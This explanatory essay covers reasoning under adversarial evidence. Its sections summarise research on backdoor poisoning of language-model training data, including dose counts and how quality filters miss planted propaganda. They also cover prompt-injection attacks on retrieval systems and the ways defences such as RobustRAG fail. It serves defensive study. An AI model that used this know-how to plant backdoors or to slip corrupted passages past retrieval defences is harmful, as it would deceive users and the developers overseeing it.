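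The economist Paul Milgrom showed that in some circumstances withholding evidence can't work. Suppose the values of used cars are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every seller has an inspection certificate showing the car's value, which they can hide but can't forge. If buyers assumed that a car without a certificate was worth the average, 50, every seller with a better car would show the certificate. The cars left without one would then average 25, so sellers with cars worth more than 25 would show theirs too, and so on. In the end only the owner of the worst car has no reason to show a certificate, so buyers are right to treat a missing certificate as a sign of a bad car.

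Milgrom's result fails if some sellers have no certificate to show. If a quarter have none, and buyers can't tell which, sellers with cars worth less than 33 can hide among them. Buyers will then value any car without a certificate at 33, which is correct on average but too high for the worst cars. If only 1% of sellers have no certificate, the cut-off falls to 9. The result also fails if certificates are expensive to show or buyers don't notice what is missing. Readers of the tobacco industry's pamphlet would have had trouble noticing, because few could have known how many studies existed.

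Even a source that hides nothing can steer a decision by choosing which evidence to gather. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who can choose how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone at least 50% likely to be guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30% if the investigation were perfect.

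The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. Each of these 60 has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge knows how the investigation works and holds no false beliefs, but decides only 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if there had been no investigation and every defendant had gone free.

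A stricter judge limits how many convictions the prosecutor can win. The share of defendants convicted can't exceed the prior probability of guilt divided by the certainty the judge requires, so if 30% of defendants are guilty, a judge who requires 90% certainty will convict at most a third of them. It would be better still if someone other than the prosecutor chose the investigation. A company that picks the tests on which customers will judge its product has the same advantage as the prosecutor, even if it publishes every score.

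### A few documents among billions

Language models' training data comes largely from the public web, where an adversary can publish anything. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute released *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study of how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish.

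A hundred malicious documents did not reliably plant the behaviour in any of the models, but 250 did in models of every size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to attack. Souly and colleagues also found that during fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training, the number of malicious examples mattered more than their percentage.

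This does not contradict Kearns and Li's theorem, which concerns a program's error on ordinary inputs. A backdoor hardly affects those inputs, so the model's average accuracy can stay almost the same. The clean text may do so little to dilute the effect because almost none of it contains the cue, so almost none of it contradicts what the model learned from the malicious documents.

The study is limited because producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the models were small compared with today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all. The attacker also has to choose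 the documents first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the finished model, so in this respect the defender is the one who can adapt.

Later studies show that neither the number nor the percentage of malicious documents is a dependable guide. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the percentage mattered for the type of attack it studied, since 2,000 malicious examples out of 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of a fixed set of malicious examples. In one experiment, a model trained on the malicious examples alone never showed the planted behaviour, but with enough clean examples of the same kind added, the behaviour appeared in 72% of the relevant responses. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could therefore wrongly conclude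 that it is harmless.

Whether the effects survive later training seems to depend on what the attacker plants. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions about rival companies in the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. At the highest dose, their largest model favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean training to follow instructions, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Less than 15% of the effect remained in the two largest models at that dose. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report that a planted behaviour survived clean later training in models with up to 4 billion parameters and grew stronger with model size. The results may differ because later training includes many balanced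 answers to ordinary questions, which can overwrite an opinion, but very little that would overwrite a response to one specific cue.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether the filters that developers use to remove poor text would catch planted comments. In a simulation using one standard, publicly available set of filters, 5.5% of web pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. The filters check for signs of low quality, and propaganda can be as well written as the rest of the page. Companies that train larger models may use other filters.

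### The cost of suspecting everyone

A reasoner who distrusts every source is also easy to exploit. According to Weatherall and colleagues, the tobacco companies wanted to create a false sense of uncertainty to delay new policies. They did not have to persuade anyone that smoking was safe. The policy makers in the model start out giving B, on average, a 25% chance of being better. A policy maker who trusts nobody will never change their initial belief, so the propagandist won't have to do anything.

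Most of the sources that a suspicious reasoner rejects may be honest. Suppose 2% of sources are deceptive, and a screening program flags 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 sources, it will flag 116, and 98 of them will be honest. If the reasoner ignores everything the program flags, it will discard about five honest sources for each deceptive one.

Discounting every source also delays correct conclusions. If a source is right 90% of the time, a very suspicious reasoner might let each of its reports multiply the odds by only 1.5 instead of 9. To move a true claim from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 10 to 1, this reasoner would need 18 independent reports that agree, instead of four. If the claim is a warning, the reasoner may accept it too late to act.

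Deceivers can also turn a rule for detecting deception against honest sources. If a system rejects any group of sites that publish the same text, someone can copy an honest site's article onto a dozen junk sites and get the honest site rejected along with them. This is a reason to count a group of copies as one source rather than reject them all.

People rarely distrust all sources equally, and unequal distrust causes other problems. Weatherall and colleagues note that some ways of discounting unreliable sources seem reasonable but can divide a community permanently. This could happen if people mostly distrust those who disagree with them, as Ann and Ben did with sources X and Y.

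A machine should be most suspicious where a lie would be most profitable. A tobacco company's report that smoking is safe deserves very little weight, but its report that smoking is dangerous deserves nearly full weight, and its report on the weather deserves about as much trust as anyone else's. Whether to check a report also depends on how much could be lost if it is false. If a check costs €50 and would prevent a loss of €20,000, it is worth making when the chance of a false report is above 0.25%. If the possible loss is only €100, that chance must be above 50%.

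### Telling bias from intent

The most direct evidence of intent is often outside the data. Oreskes and Conway used internal documents, released during lawsuits in the 1990s, to show that the tobacco industry's own research had already linked smoking to health risks while the industry was promoting doubt about them. Such records are evidence of intent because a company that had only made a mistake would not have them.

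Without such records, a reasoner can check whether the errors depend on what someone stands to gain. A miscalibrated thermometer reads two degrees high whether or not anyone has bet on the temperature. Suppose a sensor produced false spikes on three days out of 30, and all three were among the five days with the most money at stake. A fault unrelated to the betting would produce that pattern about once in 400 times. The reasoner should rank the days by the money at stake before any spike, because a sudden jump in temperature can itself attract bets. The Paris case is harder to judge for this reason, since some of the extra bets on the days of the two spikes may have been a response to the readings.

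Another useful test is to change the method without warning. Natural bias will usually stay the same, while an adversary's errors may disappear when inspectors are present or move to whatever the new method doesn't check. Secret checks at random times are particularly useful because the adversary can't be honest only when being checked. If an owner falsifies 5% of a thermometer's readings, comparing 60 randomly chosen readings with a hidden second thermometer has a 95% chance of catching at least one false reading. A false reading won't show who was responsible, and an intermittent fault could also cause one.

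Honest researchers also lose records and refuse to share data, perhaps because messy work embarrasses them or they fear competitors. Concealment is therefore weaker evidence of fraud than it seems, even in a case like Soal's, where the lost originals and his resistance to independent tests look like the behaviour of a fraud in hindsight.

Sometimes the data can't show whether a bias is deliberate. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to present controversial issues in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues modelled a journalist who follows such a policy and reports one study that favours B and one that favours A in every round. If B works 60% of the time and each study has ten trials, readers approach the truth only about a quarter as fast as they would with two randomly chosen studies. They still approach it because the studies that favour B tend to be stronger. An industry that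 wanted to slow readers down might choose the same two studies. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used the balance policy to get its side reported.

Intent is even harder to identify when the adversary works through honest people. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner describe a strategy they call "industrial selection", in which a company gives more money to scientists whose methods already tend to produce results it likes. In one of their examples, industry funded studies that measured whether a class of heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and these studies found that the drugs worked very well. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients substantially more likely to die. The research a company funds may not even be flawed. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, because it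 could then point to a cause other than smoking.

Checking each of these researchers for dishonesty would find nothing wrong, and a funder with no hidden motive could have made the same grants because those methods were cheaper or more familiar. Whatever the funder's motive, the reasoner can correct for the effect by asking what the unfunded studies would have measured. But the motive affects whether the correction will keep working, because a funder who wants a particular answer will look for a way around it.

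## Combine reports so that a minority of bad ones cannot decide the result

Even without knowing which reports are bad or what anyone's motive was, a reasoner can limit the damage by combining the reports so that no small group of them has much influence over the result. Statisticians call such methods robust.

### One wild value

Suppose ten readings of a room's temperature, in °C, are 16.8, 17.2, 17.5, 17.7, 17.9, 18.1, 18.3, 18.6, 18.9 and 19.0. A clerk typing them up leaves out a decimal point, turning 18.1 into 181, and then makes the same mistake with other readings. The table compares three ways of summarising the list. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest readings and averages the other eight. The median is the average of the two middle readings.

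| Decimal points lost | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 50.4 | 38.3 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 97.0 |

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can push it to any value. One bad reading can do this to the mean, however long the list, so the mean's breakdown point is practically zero. With ten readings, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest fails when two are bad, and the median fails when five are. Without other information, no method can have a breakdown point above half, because the bad half of the data could look exactly like honest readings from a different room.

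Protecting against bad reports makes the result somewhat less precise when all the data are good. If errors follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more readings than the mean to be equally precise. A trimmed mean that drops a tenth of the readings at each end needs only about 6% more.

### The error that remains

An estimate that hasn't broken down can still be wrong. In the 1960s the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model for studying how wrong. Most of the data come from the distribution of interest, and a share ε, the contamination share, comes from any distribution an adversary likes:

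$$\text{observed}=(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{good}+\varepsilon\times\text{anything}$$

The adversary's best attack on the median is to put all the bad values on one side, say above it. Everything below the median is then good data, and it has to make up half of the total. If the good data follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the median *m* satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(m)=\tfrac12$$

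where Φ(*m*) is the share of the bell curve below *m*. With 10% contamination, Φ(*m*) is 0.556 and the median is off by 0.14 standard deviations.

Diakonikolas and Kane's *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) deals mainly with a stronger adversary, who looks at the finished sample and replaces some of it. This adversary can cause a larger error by removing low values as well as adding high ones.

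| Contamination share | Largest error if the adversary adds values | Largest error if the adversary replaces values |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 45% | 1.3 | 1.6 |

These errors are in standard deviations and assume unlimited data. For a thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C, 10% contamination of the first kind can shift the median by 0.28 °C. After about 80 readings, this shift is larger than the typical chance error, so a reasoner worried about an adversary gains little from collecting thousands more.

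A better formula would not help, for the same reason as in Kearns and Li's theorem. An adversary who supplies 10% of the readings can make a room at 18 °C and a room at 18.56 °C produce the same mixture of readings, so any estimate will be at least 0.28 °C off in one of them.

### Many measurements at once

Robust estimation gets much harder when each item of data consists of many numbers. Suppose a hospital record holds 100 laboratory measurements, unrelated to one another and each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who wants the average patient could take the median of each measurement separately. With 10% contamination each median can be off by 0.14, and the total error, measured as a straight-line distance, is

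$$0.14\times\sqrt{100}=1.4$$

With 10,000 measurements it would be 14. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can grow in the same way.

Throwing out the records furthest from the rest doesn't reliably remove the bad ones. If each record has 100 measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical good record is about 10 away from the average because its small deviations add up. A bad record that is one standard deviation too high on every measurement is also 10 away, and none of its values is unusual. If 10% of the records are like this, they move the mean by 1.0.

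However, bad records can move the mean far only if they shift it in roughly the same direction. If they are scattered at random, their effects mostly cancel. Bad records that shift the mean in the same direction also make the data more spread out along that direction. The table shows this for a case where 10% of the records are bad and all of them lie at the same distance from the true average along one direction.

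| Distance of bad records | Error of the mean | Variance along that direction (1 in clean data) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

Bad records that cause a large error therefore also cause a large excess of variance, and records that cause no excess do little harm. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), by Diakonikolas, Kane and four co-authors, built an algorithm on this observation. In outline, its filtering method works as follows:

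1. Remove any records that are absurdly far from all the others.
2. Find the direction along which the remaining records vary most. (This is the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix, which a computer can find quickly.)
3. If the variance in that direction is about what good data should have, stop and report the ordinary mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the mean in that direction, remove the most extreme ones, and go back to step 2.

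In the last row of the table, the mean is at 1 and the bad records are at 10. Removing every record more than 5 from the mean eliminates all the bad records and only about one in 30,000 good ones. In the row for a distance of 3, the bad records overlap with the tail of the good ones. Removing every record more than 2.2 from the mean eliminates all the bad records but also about 3.5% of the good ones, which make up roughly a quarter of the records removed. The error still falls from 0.3 to about 0.05.

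The filter can afford such losses as long as it removes more bad records than good. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that for bell-curve data it can always choose a cut-off at which less than a third of the removed records are good. They also show that the final error is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

which does not depend on the number of measurements. An older method, the Tukey median, has a slightly better guarantee, but no one knows a way to compute it in a reasonable time when there are many measurements.

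The theory doesn't specify the constant, so experiments matter. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) found that the errors of earlier methods grew with the number of measurements, while the filter's error stayed almost as low as sampling noise alone would make it. It also applied the filter to genetic data from Europeans, which form a rough map of Europe when plotted along their two main directions of variation. Corrupt records spoiled the map, and the filter recovered it. Later versions are faster, and the one in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) takes time roughly proportional to the size of the dataset.

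In step 3, the researcher has to assume how much good data should vary. If real patients vary more than that, the filter will keep removing genuine records.

### When most of the data are bad

Once the bad data outnumber the good, the reasoner can't expect a single answer. Suppose only 200 of 1,000 temperature readings are genuine, and they centre on 18 °C. An adversary can arrange the other 800 into four equally convincing groups, centred on 12, 15, 21 and 24 °C. In general, as *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) explains, if a share γ of the data is good, there can be 1/γ well-separated groups, any of which could be the genuine one.

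In list-decodable learning, the program returns a short list of answers and guarantees only that one of them is close to the truth. Here the list would be the five temperatures. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), by Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, showed that this works for a wide range of problems. The list can stay short because every false answer needs a large group of bad data behind it, and an adversary with 800 readings can't build hundreds of groups as large as the honest one.

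The reasoner can then use a small amount of trusted data to pick the right answer from the list. With the usual jitter of 2 °C, the average of sixteen readings from a thermometer it has checked is typically within 0.5 °C of the truth. The candidate nearest that average will be 18 °C about 99.7% of the time. The adversary could put a false group at 18.5 °C, which sixteen readings would often fail to distinguish from the true one, but choosing it would cause an error of only half a degree.

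The advantage is greater when each record contains many measurements. The average of 16 trusted hospital records with 100 measurements each would typically be 2.5 away from the true average, because the errors in all 100 measurements add up. But choosing between two candidates depends only on where the average of the trusted records falls along the line joining the candidates, and the typical error in that position is 0.25. So trusted records that are far too few to estimate the true average accurately can still be enough to choose between candidates.

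*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) similarly uses a small trusted dataset to guard against bad suppliers when data come in batches from different suppliers. The method also considers which supplier provided each item. In experiments, it learned successfully even when more than half of the data were corrupt or useless. If no trusted data exist, a program should report the whole list.

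### Answering from each document separately

A language model with retrieval usually receives all the retrieved documents as one long text. This gives one bad document in ten far more than a tenth of the influence, because it affects how the model interprets the others and may contain instructions to ignore them. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how often false statements in the retrieved text fooled a model. The rate was 0.4% with no corrupt passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

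*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence in which the model answers the question separately from each passage, replying "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. The program then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions. Suppose six honest passages support one option and two support another. One planted passage can at most change the vote to six against three, so the same option wins whatever that passage contains.

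Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that enough answers share. The model then writes its final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again. If ten passages each produce an answer, the default settings require a keyword to appear in at least two answers, so a single planted passage that names Mount Fuji isn't enough to keep "Fuji" in the list.

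The protection is weaker when few passages are useful. The threshold falls with the number of answers so that the program doesn't throw away every keyword, and with five or fewer answers, it keeps any keyword mentioned even once. RobustRAG has another method for longer texts. The model reads each passage separately, and the program adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next word. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total, so it can't overturn a large lead.

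These limits make it possible to prove that some answers are safe. Xiang and colleagues check every final answer that an attacker could cause by planting one passage among ten, and count a question as certified only if all those answers are correct. The attacker may know the whole system and write anything in the passage. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news.

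| System | Correct with no attack | Correct under a prompt-injection attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages together | 69% | 5% | none |
| RobustRAG with keywords | 71% | 72% | 38% |

The 38% is a guaranteed minimum, while the 72% was measured against one attack, and a better attack might lower it. The certificate can be computed only for test questions, because it requires clean passages and the correct answer. A user with a new question therefore can't tell whether the answer is one of the safe ones.

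RobustRAG was moderately slower than the ordinary system, taking 1.16 to 3.65 times as long, because each of its ten readings was shorter than the ordinary system's single one. Its scores fell more on long answers than on short ones. On a test of writing short biographies, the keyword version scored 64.8 out of 100 with no attack, compared with 78.4 for the ordinary system.

Reading passages in groups gives the model more information at once, but one bad passage spoils its whole group. Ten passages make three groups of three and one group of one, so two planted passages can spoil half the groups.

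### What has come since

The main successor is *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025). It also starts by answering from each document separately, but it uses those answers only to decide which documents to trust. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the language model answers from the full text of that set. If two sets are equally large, the program prefers the one with documents that the search engine ranked higher.

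For example, if the largest sets of mutually consistent documents are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, the program picks {1, 2, 3}. The model gets whole documents instead of keywords, so much less information is lost. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. For the attack columns, one of the ten contains a planted instruction.

| System | News questions, no attack | News questions, top document bad | News questions, last document bad | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, last document bad |
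|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents together | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 10 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 79 |

Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are bad and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance of keeping any bad document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. They also tested a version designed for larger collections, corrupting up to 40% of the documents, and its accuracy fell much more slowly than RobustRAG's. But the corrupt documents in that test were always the lowest-ranked, which this version treats as least reliable.

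Researchers disagree about whether to use search rankings at all. Xiang and colleagues treat them as unreliable because attackers can manipulate them. Shen and colleagues reply that search engines have spent more than twenty years making this difficult. That argument is reasonable for a major search engine but weak for a company's internal document store, where whoever uploads a file may find it easy to rank first. ReliabilityRAG also depends on bad documents contradicting good ones, so it has no basis for excluding a false document that adds a detail no other document mentions.

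A more recent method, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), converts every small subset of the documents into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. It then looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the points, so the model does not have to answer from each document. The method's guarantee holds only if most subsets contain no bad documents. Ten documents form 45 pairs. If two documents are bad, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are bad, only 21 are, which is fewer than half. With a fifth of the documents bad, the method answered 71% of the questions in one dataset correctly, and the attack succeeded on 1%.

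### How these defences fail

The simplest way to defeat a vote is to control most of the votes. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested RobustRAG with four times as many planted passages as the usual number of honest ones. Attacks succeeded 54% to 84% of the time, and accuracy fell to between 11% and 18%. The theory predicts this, since RobustRAG has no guarantee when bad passages outnumber useful ones. The paper's own method, RAGDefender, held the attack success rate to 3%. Counting alone cannot do that, so RAGDefender must be detecting some difference between planted and honest passages. An attacker who knows the difference could try to remove it.

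An attacker may need only a few documents to get a majority. Only passages that help answer the question count, so if two out of ten help, three planted ones outnumber them. This is most likely on subjects with little trustworthy material.

A different problem arises when a question requires facts from several documents, because no single honest document may be enough to answer it. One page might name a film's director and another the director's birthplace, so neither is enough to answer where the film's director was born. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a version of RobustRAG's keyword method with one planted passage among five. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need more than one article, the defence removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses and introduced it into 15 others. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, which usually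 need only one passage, it cut the number of responses containing the attacker's answer from 64 to 42. The defence probably did worse on HotpotQA because an honest passage there often isn't enough to answer the question, while the planted one is.

Some of those responses may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong checked this for another defence, TrustRAG, which also seemed to remove 20 false answers and introduce 20. When they read the responses, they found that 16 of the removals were genuine but only 6 of the introductions were. Their results for the keyword method on Natural Questions also look better when only endorsements of the false answer are counted. A language model acting as judge found 20 endorsements with the method and 42 without a defence.

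Dahal and Xiong also built an attack in which the planted passage leads to the false answer only when combined with a genuine one. Checking one passage at a time is poorly suited to catching this, because the planted passage may contain no false answer.

### How much contamination to assume

All of these methods require the reasoner to decide how much bad data to allow for. If the assumed share is too low, the guarantee doesn't apply. If it is too high, the method discards good data. RobustRAG, for example, starts to lose legitimate keywords along with planted ones.

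When errors are accidental, an audit can be used to estimate the share of bad reports. If 3 out of 100 audited reports are wrong, the true share could plausibly be as high as 8.5%, so it is safer to assume 8.5% than 3%.

An audit is much less useful against an adversary, who can concentrate bad documents on one question. The reasoner should instead ask how many of the documents on that question one person could control. It should count independent publishers rather than pages, since one actor can pose as many. The number of pages an adversary can place may also matter more than the percentage of the whole collection they make up. Someone who can get three pages into the top ten results controls 30% of the evidence, even if the search engine covers billions of pages.

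The reasoner can also report how many bad documents the answer could withstand, instead of choosing a share in advance. Suppose seven documents support one answer and three support another. The first answer would still lead if any three documents were removed, but removing four could produce a tie. The reasoner can then say that the answer holds unless at least four of the ten documents are bad, and a reader can judge how likely that is. If the split were six to four, two bad documents could be enough to produce a tie.

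### True but unusual reports

The most serious objection to robust methods is that they also ignore true reports that happen to be unusual. A method that prevents any 10% of the data from deciding the result does so even when that 10% is right.

Suppose nine documents describe a bridge as open and one, published an hour ago, reports that it has collapsed. A driver who follows the majority will head for the bridge. Similarly, if an insurer receives nine claims of €1,000 and one of €100,000, the median claim is €1,000 but the mean is €10,900. If the large claim is genuine, an insurer that bases its premiums on the median will charge too little to cover its claims.

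In both cases the mistake is to treat disagreement as proof of error. When a rare report would matter a great deal if true, the program should pass it on for checking, even if the main estimate leaves it out. A call to the highway authority would settle the question about the bridge. Inspecting the one large claim would cost the insurer much less than inspecting them all.

A genuine minority can also look like an organised attack. Suppose 8% of the patients in a hospital's records come from a community whose blood chemistry differs slightly in many ways. Their records all shift the average in the same direction, which is the pattern the filtering algorithm is designed to detect, so it may remove most of them. The new average may describe the other 92% well, but a doctor who used it to judge what is normal would misread the results of the patients it left out.

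Since the algorithm removes records along one direction, a researcher can check which measurements define that direction and what the removed patients have in common. A faulty machine is a likely explanation if the records came from one clinic on one day. But if the patients came from many clinics over several years and share a family background, the researcher should estimate their average separately.

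## Test how a language model weighs its sources

Answering from each document separately limits the effect of one bad document. But most systems still give the model all the documents at once, and nobody has specified how much weight each should get. A tester can find out how much weight the model gives a document by changing one thing about it and measuring how much the answer changes. Several research teams did this in 2026.

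### An impossible figure among four sources

For *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote workplace chat threads in which four sources give conflicting numbers and someone asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. In one thread, an investment team wants to know a company's customer retention rate. A senior partner, a bank and a contact at another firm put it between 80% and 85%, while an analyst says 49%.

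The test varies the analyst's message. The message can contain only the number, the number with a sensible method (18 months of sales records on 2,400 accounts), or the number with that method and a 95% confidence interval of 46–52%. In the most important version, the interval is 48.97–49.03%, which is impossible with 2,400 accounts. A sample of that size should give an interval extending about two points either way, and an interval that narrow would take about ten million accounts.

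The analyst's influence is

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{model's estimate}-\text{average of the other sources}}{\text{analyst's number}-\text{average of the other sources}}$$

The score is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's number. The other three sources average about 82%, so an estimate of 66% would score about 0.5.

When the analyst was the only dissenter, describing the method moved estimates most of the way towards the analyst's number. Adding valid statistics moved them further, and adding impossible ones produced about 74% of that extra movement. Impossible statistics should have produced no extra movement, or moved estimates back, because an impossible interval is a reason to trust the analyst less. Suppose honest analysts print an impossible interval in one report in 1,000, and fabricators in one report in 20. After seeing one, a reader who was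 90% sure that the analyst was honest should be only about 15% sure.

The models did resist one kind of bluff. Technical jargon that didn't suit the task had hardly more influence than a bare number.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models the analyst's claim alone, from threads on three subjects, and asked for a statistical review. The marketing thread includes a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment that split 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are only 3,432 ways to make that split, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0003. The public health thread includes a correlation of 0.97 between two measures of a disease, but noise in the measurements limits the correlation to about 0.75. The table shows the range across models.

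| | Customer retention | Marketing | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the flaw when reviewing the claim alone | 95–100% | 0–23% | 20–97% |
| Questioned the figure while weighing all four sources | 12–29% | 1–5% | 1–6% |
| Endorsed the source anyway, after questioning it | 48–77% | 84–96% | 32–96% |

The first row covers Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. It counts only reviews that named the actual flaw, because every model criticised every claim it reviewed, including the valid ones. The other two rows come from the models' written reasoning and leave out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI does not release its reasoning.

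In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the narrow interval suspicious, gave the analyst significant weight anyway, and settled on 52–55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91. Sonnet questioned the interval more often than any other model, in 29% of its retention threads, but endorsed the analyst in about half of those. It therefore raised a doubt and acted on it in only about 15% of all its retention threads.

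Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect bad statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources. The evidence differs a lot between subjects. In marketing, the models hardly ever found the flaw even when they looked for it, so when they missed it among four sources, they lacked the knowledge to spot it. For the other two subjects, the next table gives the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over threads with different patterns of agreement. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25%.

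| Model | Retention: method only | Retention: valid figures | Retention: impossible figures | Health: method only | Health: valid figures | Health: impossible figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
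| Qwen 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

On customer retention, where the flaw is easiest to see, the impossible interval gained the analyst almost nothing with the first three models, but they didn't penalise it either. On public health, all six models gave the impossible correlation more weight than the valid one, although five had usually named the flaw when reviewing the claim alone. The public health threads are therefore the best support for the conclusion, and the 74% is an average over quite different behaviours.

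Measurements inside the two open models fit the same account. When Qwen read the claim alone, a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to tell valid figures from impossible ones with a score of 0.87, where guessing scores 0.5. With four sources in the thread, the score fell to 0.52. OLMo's fell from 0.88 to 0.56. Pradhan and Goley warn that the information might survive in a form their classifier can't detect.

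The comparison also changed both the setting and the instructions. The models that reviewed a claim alone had instructions to look for statistical problems, while the models in the threads only had to give an estimate, so some of the difference may come from the instructions.

### Instructions to check the numbers

Pradhan and Goley tested this by adding instructions to the threads. Telling the models to think carefully and evaluate all sources made almost no difference. A second instruction told them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and a third gave them a checklist of specific checks, such as the width of confidence intervals. Pradhan and Goley say these produced "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment", since models that trusted impossible figures less also trusted valid ones less. However, their figures for the checklist are more encouraging than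 this description suggests.

| Model | Impossible figures, no instruction | Valid figures, no instruction | Impossible figures, checklist | Valid figures, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
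| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The checklist widened the gap in influence between valid and impossible figures in all six models. With GPT-5.4, the influence of impossible figures fell by nearly half, while that of valid ones barely changed. Opus 4.5 went from treating the two alike to a gap of 0.22. Valid figures also lost some influence on Opus 4.5, but much less than impossible ones did. In the weaker models, Qwen and OLMo, the checklist increased the influence of impossible figures.

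The milder instruction to verify the statistics also helped Opus 4.5, which then scored 0.43 for impossible figures and 0.63 for valid ones. It didn't help Sonnet tell them apart. The scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Pradhan and Goley point out that the checklist is also unrealistic, because whoever writes it has to know the flaw in advance.

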